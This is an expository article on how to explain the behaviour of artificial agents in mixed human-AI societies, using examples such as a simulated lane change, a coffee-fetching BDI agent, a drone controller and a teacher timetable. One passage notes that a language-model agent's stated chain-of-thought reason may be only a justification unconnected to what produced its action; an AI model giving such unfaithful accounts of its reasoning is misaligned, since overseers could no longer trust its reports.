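# Explaining the behaviour of artificial agents in mixed human-AI societies

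## Agents, mixed societies and what it means to explain an action

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Agents can be physical, like warehouse robots and driverless cars, or purely software, like customer-complaint chatbots. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. *Multi-Agent Systems*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes the traditional design as a repeating cycle: the agent acts, observes how the world changes, revises its beliefs and works out what to do next. This design treats people and other machines as part of the environment, like walls or weather.

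That simplification does not hold in a multi-agent system, where several agents, some of them perhaps human, act in the same environment and respond to one another. A mixed society is a population of people and artificial agents whose actions affect one another. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) calls it a hybrid human-AI society. People in such a society will want to know why an agent acted as it did, and the explanation often has to include what another person or agent did first.

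### Traffic, teams and platforms

Traffic is the most familiar case. A driverless car shares the road with human drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and other driverless cars, and *Multi-Agent Systems* points out that these road users are not a team. Each has its own destination and must avoid the others while guessing from their movements where they are going.

Members of a work team, by contrast, share an overarching goal. For example, a software agent that coordinates the care of a patient who sees several doctors must decide which doctor needs which piece of news, often without knowing what each of them plans to do, and every needless alert distracts someone. Such agents are still fairly rare in dangerous work. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a dissertation whose applications include firefighting, Verhagen (2026) observes that the agents used in such work are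 often tools under direct human control. To become teammates, they would need more autonomy, and they and the people around them would have to depend on each other more. Both changes affect what people need to know about the agent.

On an online platform, the agent may be a recommender system, which selects what each user sees next. Han and colleagues describe a loop in which recommendations shape users' future interests, and those users' behaviour supplies the data developers use to train later systems. People and software adapt to each other, even if neither intends the result.

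In all three cases, a full description of one member would not be enough to predict how the whole will behave. The formal model in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows why. At each moment *t*, every agent picks an action based on its own observations so far. The system then moves from its present state *s*ₜ to the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ with probability *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the list of all the agents' actions. Somebody who knew one agent's policy perfectly could fill in only one entry of that list, and only if they also knew the agent's observations, which depend on what the other agents have done.

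Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots that behaved at random significantly improved coordination among the people connected to them in a network. Examining one of those bots by itself would not have revealed any coordination. They also cite work on repeated cooperation dilemmas, games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if all cooperate. In these games, players who always cooperated could stabilise cooperation even among more self-interested people. However, these agents were very simple, and the mathematical models that extend such results are highly stylised. In some models, the benefit of unconditional cooperators depends on how individuals adapt to success and failure. The models also tend to assume that artificial agents act independently, whereas a company that owns a thousand of them may coordinate their actions. The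 evidence therefore supports the claim that such effects can exist, but how large they are with today's far more complex agents is an open question.

### Three kinds of agent, by what an observer can inspect

*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) argues that a benchmark score or a compliant output is not enough evidence when agents persuade, coordinate and decide inside human institutions. It proposes tracing an agent's behaviour to its sources, much as social scientists trace human behaviour to motives and circumstances, while remembering that the agent is an engineered system. How far this is possible depends on the agent's design, because some designs give an observer far more to examine than others.

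The programmer of a BDI agent writes its beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly into its code. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents such a program as a tree, with a goal at the top, alternative ways of reaching it below, and single actions at the ends of the branches. In his example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee has three options: free but poor coffee from the kitchen, if it has a staff card; decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in; or good but expensive coffee from a shop, if it has money. The program checks each condition as a belief and stores the ranking of the options as a preference. An observer who asks why the agent went to the shop can look up its goal, its belief that Ann was out, and its ranking of the remaining options.

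Agents that learn by reinforcement learning are harder to interpret. The designer specifies a numerical reward, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions increase it. For a driverless car, the reward might combine journey time and sideways acceleration, each with its own weight. An observer can inspect that formula, the agent's observations and its actions. If the policy is a neural network, the observer can also inspect its parameters and rerun the policy in a simulator under altered conditions. The observer will not find a belief or a reason expressed in words. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI in decision making, notes that a complete explanation of a deep neural network should reveal all its internal parameters and the mathematics behind it. A passenger could not use such an explanation, although it would be accurate.

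A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Some of the text it produces triggers further operations, such as a web search or a message to another agent. Many of these models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer or an action. An observer may be able to read the agent's instructions, the log of what it did and, where the developer discloses it, the chain of thought. The chain of thought appears especially useful for explaining the agent's behaviour, since it often refers to goals and beliefs in ordinary language.

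The reason a language model states is less reliable than the coffee agent's stored beliefs, though. In a BDI agent, the belief that Ann is out is a condition the program tests before it acts. With a language model, the sentence giving the reason might have had little to do with the action, and may be only a justification. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which compares research on explainable AI with European law, uses that term for an account that tells people why a decision is a good one without necessarily describing the process that led to it. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the behaviour, should therefore be tested in a language-model agent rather than assumed.

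### The words for explaining

The explainee is the person an explanation is meant for. A passenger, the driver in the next lane and an accident investigator may all be explainees for the same manoeuvre, but they will not all want the same thing from an explanation.

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, as in "why this rather than that?" The alternative that the explainee expected is called the foil, and Winikoff calls what actually happened the fact. The explainee often leaves the foil unspoken, but the explanation depends on it. Suppose the coffee agent has fetched its own staff card on the way to the kitchen, although a colleague's card was also available. If asked simply why the agent did so, Winikoff's method returns six items, including the goal of kitchen coffee, Ann's absence from her office and a preference for the kitchen over the shop. If asked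 why the agent took its own card *instead of the colleague's*, the method returns only two: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use that one. The method omits the other reasons because they would have been just as true if the agent had taken the colleague's card.

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different. Sources differ on how counterfactuals relate to foils. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of explanation in logic-based AI, counts counterfactuals as one way of giving a contrastive explanation. Winikoff distinguishes the two because a "why this rather than that?" question is about something the agent did, while a counterfactual question is about something that never happened. The distinction is worth keeping because an observer may know what the agent would have done in other circumstances and still be unable to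 say why.

Three more words cause much of the confusion in this field. Transparency means that information about the agent is available. Interpretability means that a particular observer can understand that information. An explanation is an answer to a question about the agent, given by someone, possibly the agent itself.

These do not always occur together. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) gives the example of an object that falls from a table. Any onlooker can see it fall, but how well they understand the event depends on how much physics they know. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) illustrates the step from transparency to explanation with a rescue robot working alongside a person. The robot discloses its recommendation when it says that the team should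 search the kitchen, and explains it when it adds that its sensors have detected two people trapped there.

Other researchers distinguish these terms differently or not at all. Verhagen and colleagues collected published definitions of transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability, and found that at least one definition of each term referred to how well people can understand the system. So when a study reports that "transparency" improved a team's work, readers should check whether the participants saw more data or received an answer.

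*Agent-Based Explanations in AI*, by Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, formally defines explanation in terms of interpretation. *I*_A(*X*) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how easily an observer A makes sense of an object *X*, such as a road sign or a neural network. To explain *X* is to produce another object *X*′ such that, for some observer A, *I*_A(*X*′) > *I*_A(*X*). Nobody can measure these numbers directly, but the definition requires only their order. The subscript may be the most useful part of the definition, because an *X*′ that is easier for A may be no easier for B. For example, an engineer's diagram of a car's planning software could explain it very well to another engineer but not help a passenger understand it. The definition also allows an *X*′ that is easy to understand but wrong, so Ciatto and colleagues add a separate requirement of fidelity, which says that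 a model offered as an explanation of another must behave similarly on the same data.

### A lane change

Gyevnár and colleagues tested explanations written by language models on ten simulated driving scenarios. In one, two vehicles are on a road with two parallel lanes and a T-junction ahead. Vehicle 0, a self-driving car, is in the right-hand lane, and vehicle 1 is in the left. Vehicle 1 cuts in ahead of vehicle 0 and slows down rapidly, a sign that it is going to turn right at the junction. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane and carries on. Vehicle 2, which is waiting at the junction, gives way to both.

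One of the questions they ask their system about it is "Why did vehicle 0 not go straight?" The foil here is explicit, as the explainee expected the car to stay in its lane. "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" doesn't specify a foil, so the explainee might have expected the car to brake or to sound its horn. Another question, about what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not changed lanes, requires a counterfactual.

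Someone who asks what vehicle 0 was trying to achieve wants a reason explanation, which explains an action by the agent's beliefs, goals and preferences. A passenger who felt the car swerve would probably ask for this. In the simulation, a vehicle's goal is a place it is trying to reach, and the other vehicles generally cannot observe that goal. Vehicle 0 has to infer what vehicle 1 is about to do from the way vehicle 1 slows down, and a person watching from the pavement has to interpret vehicle 0's movements in much the same way.

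An engineer might ask instead how the planner produced the move. This calls for a mechanistic explanation, which describes the internal process behind an action. The vehicles in this simulation plan by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of manoeuvres in simulated futures, scores them by the reward they bring, concentrates the search on the more promising ones and selects the best one to carry out. Like the reinforcement-learning agent, the planner is guided by a numerical reward. It produces no chain of thought. The engineer's explanation would describe branches and scores, and need not include the purpose "in order to avoid vehicle 1".

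An outcome explanation describes how several agents' actions together produced a result. Here, it would explain why the traffic ended up with vehicle 0 in the left lane, vehicle 1 slowing in the right and vehicle 2 still waiting at the junction. Each vehicle chose only its own part in that arrangement, in response to what it could see of the others. A road authority that kept finding queues at this junction would need an outcome explanation. So would anyone investigating the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, which Gyevnár and colleagues cite as an example of how systems of many autonomous agents can erode human oversight. In both cases, even a perfect account of one vehicle or trading program would leave out what the others were doing.

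## How explanations by reasons, mechanisms and outcomes differ

The theory of reason explanations comes from research on how people explain one another's behaviour. According to Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, people first judge whether the person acted intentionally. They explain unintentional behaviour, such as tripping or bursting into tears, by naming a cause, and assume only that it produced the behaviour. When an action is intentional, they assume that the person wanted some outcome, believed the action would lead to it, formed an intention to act, had the skill to carry it out and was aware of doing so.

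People largely agree about which behaviours are intentional. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, reports an experiment in which participants rated how intentional twenty behaviours were. On average, two participants' ratings correlated at 0.64. About half received a definition of intentionality beforehand, but it did not affect how well they agreed.

### Reasons, their history and what made the action possible

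When people explain an intentional action, they give the agent's reasons about 80 per cent of the time. Malle counts three kinds of mental state as reasons: beliefs, desires, and valuings, such as enjoying the action for its own sake. A reason explanation takes the agent's point of view. If a student rushes off because she thinks she is late for class, that explanation is true even if she has plenty of time. The reasons must also make the action look sensible. Thinking she was late would not explain the rush if she did not want to be on time, but listeners assume that she did, so speakers can usually give just one reason.

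Sometimes people explain an action by citing whatever gave the agent those reasons, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. Knobe and Malle's *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior* compares two answers to the question of why a woman called Jessie punished her son. One is that she thought he had broken the window, and the other is that she is a tyrant. Jessie may well have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment. Her tyranny was surely not part of her reasoning, but it may still have led her to punish him without her considering it.

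People can also take an agent's reasons for granted and explain how it managed to act. For example, they might say that a basketball player made her free throws because she had practised all week. Malle calls practice, skill and opportunity "enabling factors", and people mention them mostly when an action is hard or its motive is obvious. In one study, participants gave enabling factors for 40 per cent of such actions and for only 6 per cent of easy actions with less obvious motives.

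These distinctions also apply to the lane change that Gyevnár and colleagues simulated. Vehicle 0's reason might be that it wanted to pass a car that was slowing down. The causal history of that reason would include the engineers' decision to reward short journeys. The free left lane was an enabling factor. A mechanistic explanation describes the process that turns the agent's goals and beliefs into an action, whereas the causal history covers how the agent came to have them.

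Which kind of explanation people give depends partly on what they know and partly on the impression they want to make. People give more causal histories for other people's actions than for their own, and Malle suggests this is because they rarely know other people's reasons in detail. They give reasons, especially beliefs, to make an agent look rational, and causal histories to make the agent's action seem less deliberate and less blameworthy. The companies that build artificial agents could have the same motives. For example, a manufacturer asked why its car swerved could make a true statement about the training data without saying what the car was trying to do.

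### Stances and questions from other fields

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances that an observer can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, the observer predicts from the system's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, which anyone playing against a chess program takes, the observer works out what the system ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

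Prediction gets faster but less reliable as one moves from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance. A design-stance prediction about an alarm clock fails if the clock is broken, and an intentional-stance prediction can also fail because a working system does something unreasonable. But a pedestrian who has two seconds to decide whether a driverless car will stop cannot calculate the forces on its brakes or the output of its planner. The pedestrian only has time to use the intentional stance and assume that the car has seen them and wants to avoid them. Reason explanations belong to the intentional stance and mechanistic ones mostly to the design stance, while the physical stance is used for faults such as worn brakes and failed sensors.

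Biologists have a different way of dividing up "why". Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, took over four questions that Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how Rahwan gathered 22 colleagues, from fields as far apart as robotics and anthropology, to call for a new science of machine behaviour based on them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* summarises the questions as they apply to machines:

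- *Mechanism*: what inside the machine produces the behaviour?
- *Development*: how did the machine take in information from its environment and turn it into behaviour?
- *Function*: which consequences of the behaviour make machines of this kind more or less common?
- *Evolution*: how do past environments and human decisions still influence the machine?

For vehicle 0, the mechanism is the tree search. Development would cover any tuning or training before the car went on the road, and evolution whatever its software inherited from earlier versions. Function is easy to confuse with the agent's goal. A recommender system may spread from platform to platform because it keeps users watching and so earns money, even if the only goal its engineers gave it was to predict ratings accurately. Profit would then explain why there are so many such recommenders, but not why one of them suggested a particular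 film.

Development and evolution overlap with Malle's causal history of reasons. A researcher could answer all four questions about vehicle 0 without telling the passenger what the car was trying to do.

### Why people want only part of the answer

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and concluded that most explainable AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He thinks this is risky because the experts who best understand a decision-making model are badly placed to judge what is useful to a lay person.

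One of his main findings is that explanations are contrastive, so a different foil calls for a different answer. For example, vehicle 0 moved left rather than braking because braking would have delayed it. But if the question is why it made the same manoeuvre then rather than ten seconds earlier, the answer is that vehicle 1 had not yet cut in at the earlier time.

People also select which causes to include in an explanation. The lane change had countless causes, including the width of the road, the working sensors and the passenger's decision to travel that morning. People rarely expect to hear them all, so they pick one or two. Miller stresses that cognitive biases influence this choice.

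Miller found that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, and that a statistical generalisation satisfies people only if it comes with a cause. Suppose the passenger hears that cars cutting in and braking near a junction usually turn off there. This is evidence for what vehicle 1 was about to do, and it becomes an explanation when someone adds that drivers slow down because they cannot take the corner at full speed.

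Finally, explanations are social, because an explainer transfers knowledge to somebody else and shapes the explanation around what that person already seems to believe. For example, a passenger who was reading needs to be told that vehicle 1 braked, unlike one who watched it happen.

Miller's evidence is about how people explain things to each other. He extends it to machines using de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kinds of explanation from them. This prediction about behaviour is plausible, but only studies of people who deal with artificial agents can confirm it.

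### Three answers about one lane change

People explain selectively, so an explainer may answer one question about the lane change well and not answer the others. The following are possible full answers to all three.

Vehicle 0's goal was to get through the junction without delay. It inferred from vehicle 1's braking that vehicle 1 was about to turn right, predicted a delay behind it, and chose the free left lane over slowing down.

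The planner produced the move through a tree search, which compared several options, including staying behind vehicle 1 and moving left. The lane change ended with the highest score.

The traffic ended up as it did because vehicle 1, which was slowing, cut in front of vehicle 0 and left the neighbouring lane free. Vehicle 0 moved into that lane, so a car was now approaching the junction in each lane. Vehicle 2 had to give way to both and stayed where it was.

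A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A passenger who believes that the car follows a fixed rule, "overtake anything slower than you", is wrong about the mechanism but may be right that the car made its move in order to get past. A car with a neural network in place of the tree search could have made the same move for the same reason.

An engineer can make the opposite mistake by describing the mechanism correctly but giving a false reason. For example, she might report all the scores accurately but tell the passenger that the car was avoiding a collision, when neither branch involved a collision and the two differed only in journey time.

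Or suppose that vehicle 1 was slowing down because of a fault and was not going to turn. Vehicle 0 still moved left because it expected vehicle 1 to turn, so the reason explanation remains true, just as the student still rushed off because she thought she was late. An outcome explanation that included vehicle 1's turn would be false.

Vehicle 0's lane change was part of the reason vehicle 2 had to wait before pulling out, but nothing in the scenario suggests that vehicle 0 was trying to make it wait. An accident investigator might get the whole sequence of movements right and still conclude that vehicle 0 changed lanes in order to stop vehicle 2 from pulling out, which would blame the car for something it was not doing.

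### From one agent's action to another's

In the lane change, vehicle 0's reason depended on something vehicle 1 had done. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) gives a formal definition of explanation that can trace such links. The definition applies to a story *s*, a list of actions in the order they happened, and an effect φ, a statement that was false at the start of the story and true at the end.

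The primary cause of φ is the action that switched it from false to true, provided that no later action switched it back. Earlier actions also count as causes if they made the primary cause possible or made it effective. Khan applies this rule repeatedly, working backwards through the story. An action *a*, performed at time *t*, then explains φ if either of these conditions holds:

- *a* is a cause of φ in the sense just given; or
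- some other action *a*′ explains φ, the agent of *a*′ performed it with an intention ψ that the agent did not have at the start, and *a* caused the agent to have ψ.

In Khan's example, which involves rescue drones and a controller, a drone must get from its base to a destination. It can fly through point 1 or point 2, and it initially intends to go through point 1. The controller knows there is a thunderstorm at point 1, but the drone does not. After the drone takes off, the controller warns it of the storm and then asks it to visit point 2. The drone flies to point 2 and on to its destination.

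The primary cause of the drone's visit to point 2 is its flight there. This explanation is correct but, as Khan remarks, hardly useful. The take-off is also a cause by Khan's definition, because the drone could not have flown anywhere from the ground. In Malle's terms, it is an enabling factor. The controller's request is not a cause in this model, because the drone is physically able to fly to point 2 whether or not anyone has asked it to.

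Under the second condition, the controller's request explains the drone's visit to point 2. The drone flew there with the intention of visiting it. It did not have that intention at the start, and Khan's analysis is that the request caused it. An investigator who looked only at what made the flight possible, and ignored what the drone intended, would not have traced the visit to the controller.

In Khan's formalism, however, an agent intends whatever is true on every path by which it can still achieve its goals. Once the drone knows about the storm, it can reach its destination only through point 2. It therefore seems to count as intending to go there before the controller asks, which would make the warning the cause and the request redundant. Adding a third, storm-free route would separate the effects of the warning and the request, because the warning alone would then leave the drone with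 a choice. Either explanation traces the change of course to the controller, but the difference would matter to anyone reviewing the mission, because a drone that changes course when it learns of a danger needs less supervision than one that does so only when told.

Khan's approach also avoids a well-known problem with counterfactual tests of causation. Under a simple test of this kind, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose a second controller had been about to send the same request a minute later. The drone would then have ended up at point 2 even without the first request, so the simple test does not count that request as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by applying it only under selected conditions. Khan's definition instead identifies the action that actually changed the drone's decision.

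The definition rests on the generous assumptions that every agent can observe every action and that a drone always adopts a request as its highest priority. More seriously, Khan leaves identifying the intention behind an action to a separate black-box module and takes its output as given. Identifying the intention is easy for a BDI agent, but it is most of the difficulty in explaining the behaviour of a learned policy or a language model.

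This explanation has the same structure as the one involving the controller's request, although vehicle 1 did not ask vehicle 0 for anything. By braking, vehicle 1 changed what vehicle 0 expected, and so what vehicle 0 intended to do. One could also ask why vehicle 1 cut in, just as Khan notes that one could ask why the controller made its request. The definition sets no stopping point for these questions. People stop when the explainee has heard enough, which is again Miller's point about selection.

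### Why reasons do not add up to an outcome

Two driverless cars might meet at a one-lane bridge and each stop to let the other cross, so that neither moves. Each car's reasons explain why it stopped. To explain the standstill, which neither car was trying to cause, an observer must also know a fact about the pair, which is that each car is waiting for a movement the other will not make.

Timing can matter as much. When a thousand trading programs each sell some shares to limit their losses, buyers may absorb the sales if they are spread over a day, but the price may collapse if they all happen within one minute, even though each program's reason for selling is the same.

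Malle distinguishes aggregate groups, whose members do the same thing independently, from jointly acting groups, which deliberate and act as one. Many New Yorkers going to the same art exhibition are an aggregate group, while an art club going there acts jointly. The New Yorkers' attendance is the sum of their separate decisions. Since they may have had very different reasons, people tend to explain such behaviour by a shared background, perhaps a good review, instead of listing each person's reasons.

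When a group acts jointly, adding up its members' individual reasons can give the wrong answer. Malle adapts an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a six-member committee decides whether to offer someone a job. The committee votes separately on each premise: whether it wants to hire now, whether this is the best candidate, and whether the candidate is available.

| Member | Hire now? | Best candidate? | Available? | Would make the offer if deciding alone? |
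|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority of the committee accepts each premise, so the committee makes the offer, although four of its six members would have rejected it. Someone who interviewed the members about their private opinions would predict the wrong decision. The committee's own reasons, and the procedure that produced them, explain the decision. Malle argues that without such a procedure there is no group agent, only several people trying to work out what the others think.

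Malle describes aggregate groups and groups that act jointly, and traffic fits neither description. The three vehicles at the junction were not an aggregate group, because they did different things and responded to each other. They were not acting jointly either, because they had no shared plan or procedure. Much of what happens in mixed societies is probably like this. Outcome explanations add the most in these cases, because they must include the order of events and how each agent reacted to the others. Working out how much each agent contributed to the result takes further calculation.

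If instead all three vehicles belonged to one fleet and a central program assigned their lanes, the program's joint plan would best explain the arrangement. Each car could truthfully report that it took its lane because the program told it to, a reason that leads, as with the drone, to another agent's action.

Outsiders may not know which kind of group they are looking at, and the wording of an explanation can mislead them. Malle notes that people give reasons for a group's behaviour when they want to portray the group as acting jointly. Saying that the trading programs "wanted to get out of the market" therefore suggests a shared plan they may never have had. *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* also reports experiments in which the more people attributed a mind to a group, the less they attributed minds to its members. Somebody who thinks of "the swarm" as the agent may therefore be slower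 to ask what any one program in it was doing.

### Whether artificial agents have reasons at all

A sceptic might reject all reason explanations of vehicle 0. They would argue that the car has a reward formula and a search procedure, so saying it "wanted" to get past is a figure of speech, and an honest explainer would describe the mechanism instead.

Malle's own theory gives the sceptic some support. According to his 2010 article, a reason explanation presupposes that the agent consciously considered the reason when deciding to act. If that is part of what a reason explanation means, "vehicle 0 moved left because it expected a delay" is true only if vehicle 0 is conscious, which hardly anyone would claim.

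Having a mechanism does not rule out an explanation by reasons, however. Human decisions also have a mechanism, made of neurons, yet we still accept that the student rushed off because she thought she was late. The sceptic needs to say what people have, besides a mechanism, that vehicle 0 lacks.

Malle considers a similar objection about groups, that a company's intentions are only metaphorical. He replies that the concept of intention belongs to ordinary people, who apply it without looking for a physical substrate. They rely on context and on cues such as movement, and they readily see minds in animals, gods and computers. In his view, a scholar who restricts the word to creatures with the right kind of brain is introducing a new concept and should give it a new name. Malle also cites pilot data in which people rated sentences such as "Some corporations want lower taxes" on a scale from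 1 (figuratively true) to 7 (literally true), with an average rating of 6.1.

This is good evidence, though from a pilot study, that people are not speaking in metaphors, at least about corporations. It does not show that what they say is true, because people can mean something literally and still be mistaken.

Dennett's defence is stronger because it depends on what the system does. He held that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour, there is nothing more to its having them. He imagined Martians who could calculate every physical movement on Earth in advance. They could predict which sounds a stockbroker would make when placing an order, but they would miss that countless other sounds and finger movements would have placed the same order. On this view, the intentional stance reveals a real pattern that a purely mechanistic account leaves out.

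An explanation can fairly easily predict behaviour and still be wrong. A thermostat, for example, behaves as though it wanted the room to be warm. Similarly, if vehicle 0 always moved left at this junction, whatever the traffic, the explanation "It wanted to get past vehicle 1" would predict the lane change perfectly but would be wrong.

Intervening in the simulation tests a proposed reason more strictly. An investigator can rerun the simulation with vehicle 1 holding its speed. If vehicle 0 moved left to avoid a delay, it should now stay in its lane. It should also stay if the investigator changes its goal so that it has to turn right at the junction. If it moves left in both reruns, the proposed reason is false. The coffee agent that Winikoff describes would pass a similar test, because it should go to Ann's office instead of the shop if its belief that she is out is changed.

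Interventions can also separate reasons that normally go together. Vehicle 0 may have changed lanes to spare its passenger a sharp stop, not to avoid a delay. If vehicle 1 slows down very gently, a car that aims to save time should still move left, while one that aims only for a smooth ride has no need to.

A reason that passes such tests should count as an explanation, because something in the agent plays the role that a belief or goal plays in a person, at least in the situations the investigator tried. The sceptic is still right that the tests do not establish awareness. People blame agents more for what they do intentionally, so a listener who hears that the car "wanted" something may blame it as they would a human driver. Anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by reasons should be ready to correct that inference.

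## What an explanation has to contain, and for whom

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, set two conditions for a useful explanation. It must be truthful, and it must reduce the explainee's uncertainty about the thing explained or improve their predictions of it. Both conditions are needed, because a false explanation can still predict behaviour well, and a passenger may have no use for a true one, such as the planner's list of scores. To check the second condition, they would compare what the explainee infers from past observations with and without the explanation. In practice, experimenters usually ask people to predict what an agent will do.

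Some explainees, such as a person refused a loan, mainly want to know whether a decision was fair and whether to fight it, rather than to predict what the agent will do. Woodgate and colleagues cover such cases in a separate list of what an explanation in a multi-agent system should help people understand: which of the agent's properties and constraints influenced the decision, how the system weighed conflicting preferences, and why it reached this outcome instead of another. The last item is the contrast Miller found in everyday explanations. The weighing of preferences matters a great deal when an agent serves several people, though it hardly comes up when the agent serves only one.

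### Who is asking, and from where

Woodgate and colleagues describe explainees' needs along four dimensions. The epistemic dimension is the explainee's standpoint, meaning whether they look at the whole system or one interaction, and whether they look from inside or outside. The functional dimension covers the system's own properties and how it makes decisions. The temporal dimension concerns whether the event is past, present or future, and whether the explanation will go out of date. The social dimension concerns whether the people and agents involved are individuals or groups, and whether they meet once or repeatedly.

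The passenger in vehicle 0 is inside the event, asks about one manoeuvre and wants an answer within seconds. A road authority that studies queues at the junction looks at the whole system from outside, over months, and may need a new explanation whenever a manufacturer updates its software. People's needs also change as they become familiar with a system. A commuter who rides in the same car every day will probably stop asking about lane changes.

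The same article distinguishes four human audiences. End users, who act on the agent's decisions, want explanations that give them confidence in it. People affected by the decisions want to know whether the agent treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Regulators want to be sure that the agent decides safely and efficiently, and developers want to find and fix faults. Confidence is a doubtful goal for end users, because an explanation that reveals a mistake should lower their confidence. A better goal would be calibrated trust, which means relying on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

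### A timetable for two teachers

When an agent decides for several people at once, each may be unsure of its goal, because that goal depends on what the others wanted. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that explanations matter even more here than for an image classifier, whose goal everybody agrees on. A person who got less than another needs to hear about the other's preferences and about fairness. The explainer must also decide how much of the other person's private information to reveal.

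One of their examples is a program that schedules two teachers, Alice and Bob, in the same classroom. Each must teach for four hours, and they cannot teach at the same time.

| | Cannot teach | Can teach | Prefers | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | after 2 pm | 8–10 am | 10 am–2 pm | 8 am–noon |
| Bob | before 9 am or after 4 pm | 9–10 am and 3–4 pm | 10 am–3 pm | noon–4 pm |

Two of Alice's four hours fall outside the time she prefers, compared with one of Bob's, so she may feel that the program favoured him. Kraus and colleagues leave open what the program should tell her, but the table contains a good answer. If each teacher works in one unbroken block, no other timetable is possible. Nobody can start before 8 am, so whoever teaches second cannot finish before 4 pm. Alice cannot teach after 2 pm, so Bob must go second. He cannot stay past 4 pm, so Alice must start at 8 am. Their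 limits left the program no choice, so it did not weigh her wishes against Bob's.

Bob's question is harder to answer. Suppose he wants to avoid the hour from 3 to 4 pm and asks what he could change. Changing his own availability would hardly help, since he would have to start at 6 am to finish before Alice's latest possible block. But if Alice could start at 7 am, he could finish at 3 pm. The useful answer therefore reveals something about Alice's availability that she may not want him to know. A bank doesn't face this difficulty when it tells an applicant which of her own details counted against her.

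Kraus and colleagues ask whether the program should tell Bob about Alice's limits if the two are friends, and whether it should if they have never met. Vague wording would not protect her privacy much. If Bob hears only that no other timetable was possible, he can probably work out that Alice cannot teach late, because only her limits could be the reason. In a hospital rota with forty nurses, the same sentence would reveal almost nothing about any of them.

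Kraus and colleagues propose choosing among possible explanations with a model that predicts which one will satisfy a given person most. In another of their examples, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is upset that she gets out first. The system could tell him that dropping her off first adds only 5 minutes to his trip, whereas dropping him off first would add 15 to hers. It could also tell him that sharing saves him $10, which might please him more but does not explain the order of the stops.

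Satisfaction is therefore a risky target even if the system tells only the truth, as Kraus and colleagues assume it will. They list concealment among the ethical problems to be solved. They ran no experiment, so their proposal leaves open whether such explanations would make people like Bob more satisfied.

### One refusal at three levels

Audiences also differ in the vocabulary they can follow. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025) designed a way to explain the same behaviour in three vocabularies. The explanations start from the log that a BDI agent's software keeps as it runs. A program turns this log into a narrative, a series of events described in plain sentences. When somebody asks about an event, the program picks out the earlier events that caused it.

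Their running example comes from a textbook on Jason, a programming language for BDI agents. A household robot fetches beer for its owner, and the health authorities have set a limit of ten a day. One day the robot refuses. The explanation depends on the level:

- *Domain level*, for users: the robot refused because it had checked the request against the daily limit and could not satisfy it.
- *Design level*, for software architects: the robot told the owner "too much beer" because its goal that the owner should have a beer had failed, and it had formed an intention to deal with the failure using a plan called "too_much_beer".
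- *Implementation level*, for developers: in reasoning cycle 11, the robot received the owner's message and created a goal. It found one plan whose conditions held, selected it, created an intention, sent the refusal and deleted the goal.

Each level has its own set of events. A function *b* links an event to the events one level down from which it was built, and a function ρ gives the events that explain it at its own level. The levels also have to agree. If *x* explains *y* at the upper level, the lower-level events behind *x* must help to explain those behind *y*:

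*x* ∈ ρ(*y*), *x*′ ∈ *b*(*x*) and *y*′ ∈ *b*(*y*) together imply *x*′ ∈ ρ(*y*′).

The robot's log shows why users and developers need different levels of explanation. Its last line records that the robot removed the goal of getting the owner a beer because it had achieved that goal. A developer would understand that the refusal plan had finished, but the owner, who didn't get a beer, would think the robot was confused or lying.

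The lower level also contains details that the upper level omits. In the program that Yan and colleagues print, the robot refuses only if the owner has already had *more than* ten beers, so it would serve an eleventh. A developer could trace the refusal to that rule and notice the error. The domain-level explanation mentions only "the daily limit", which makes the program look correct.

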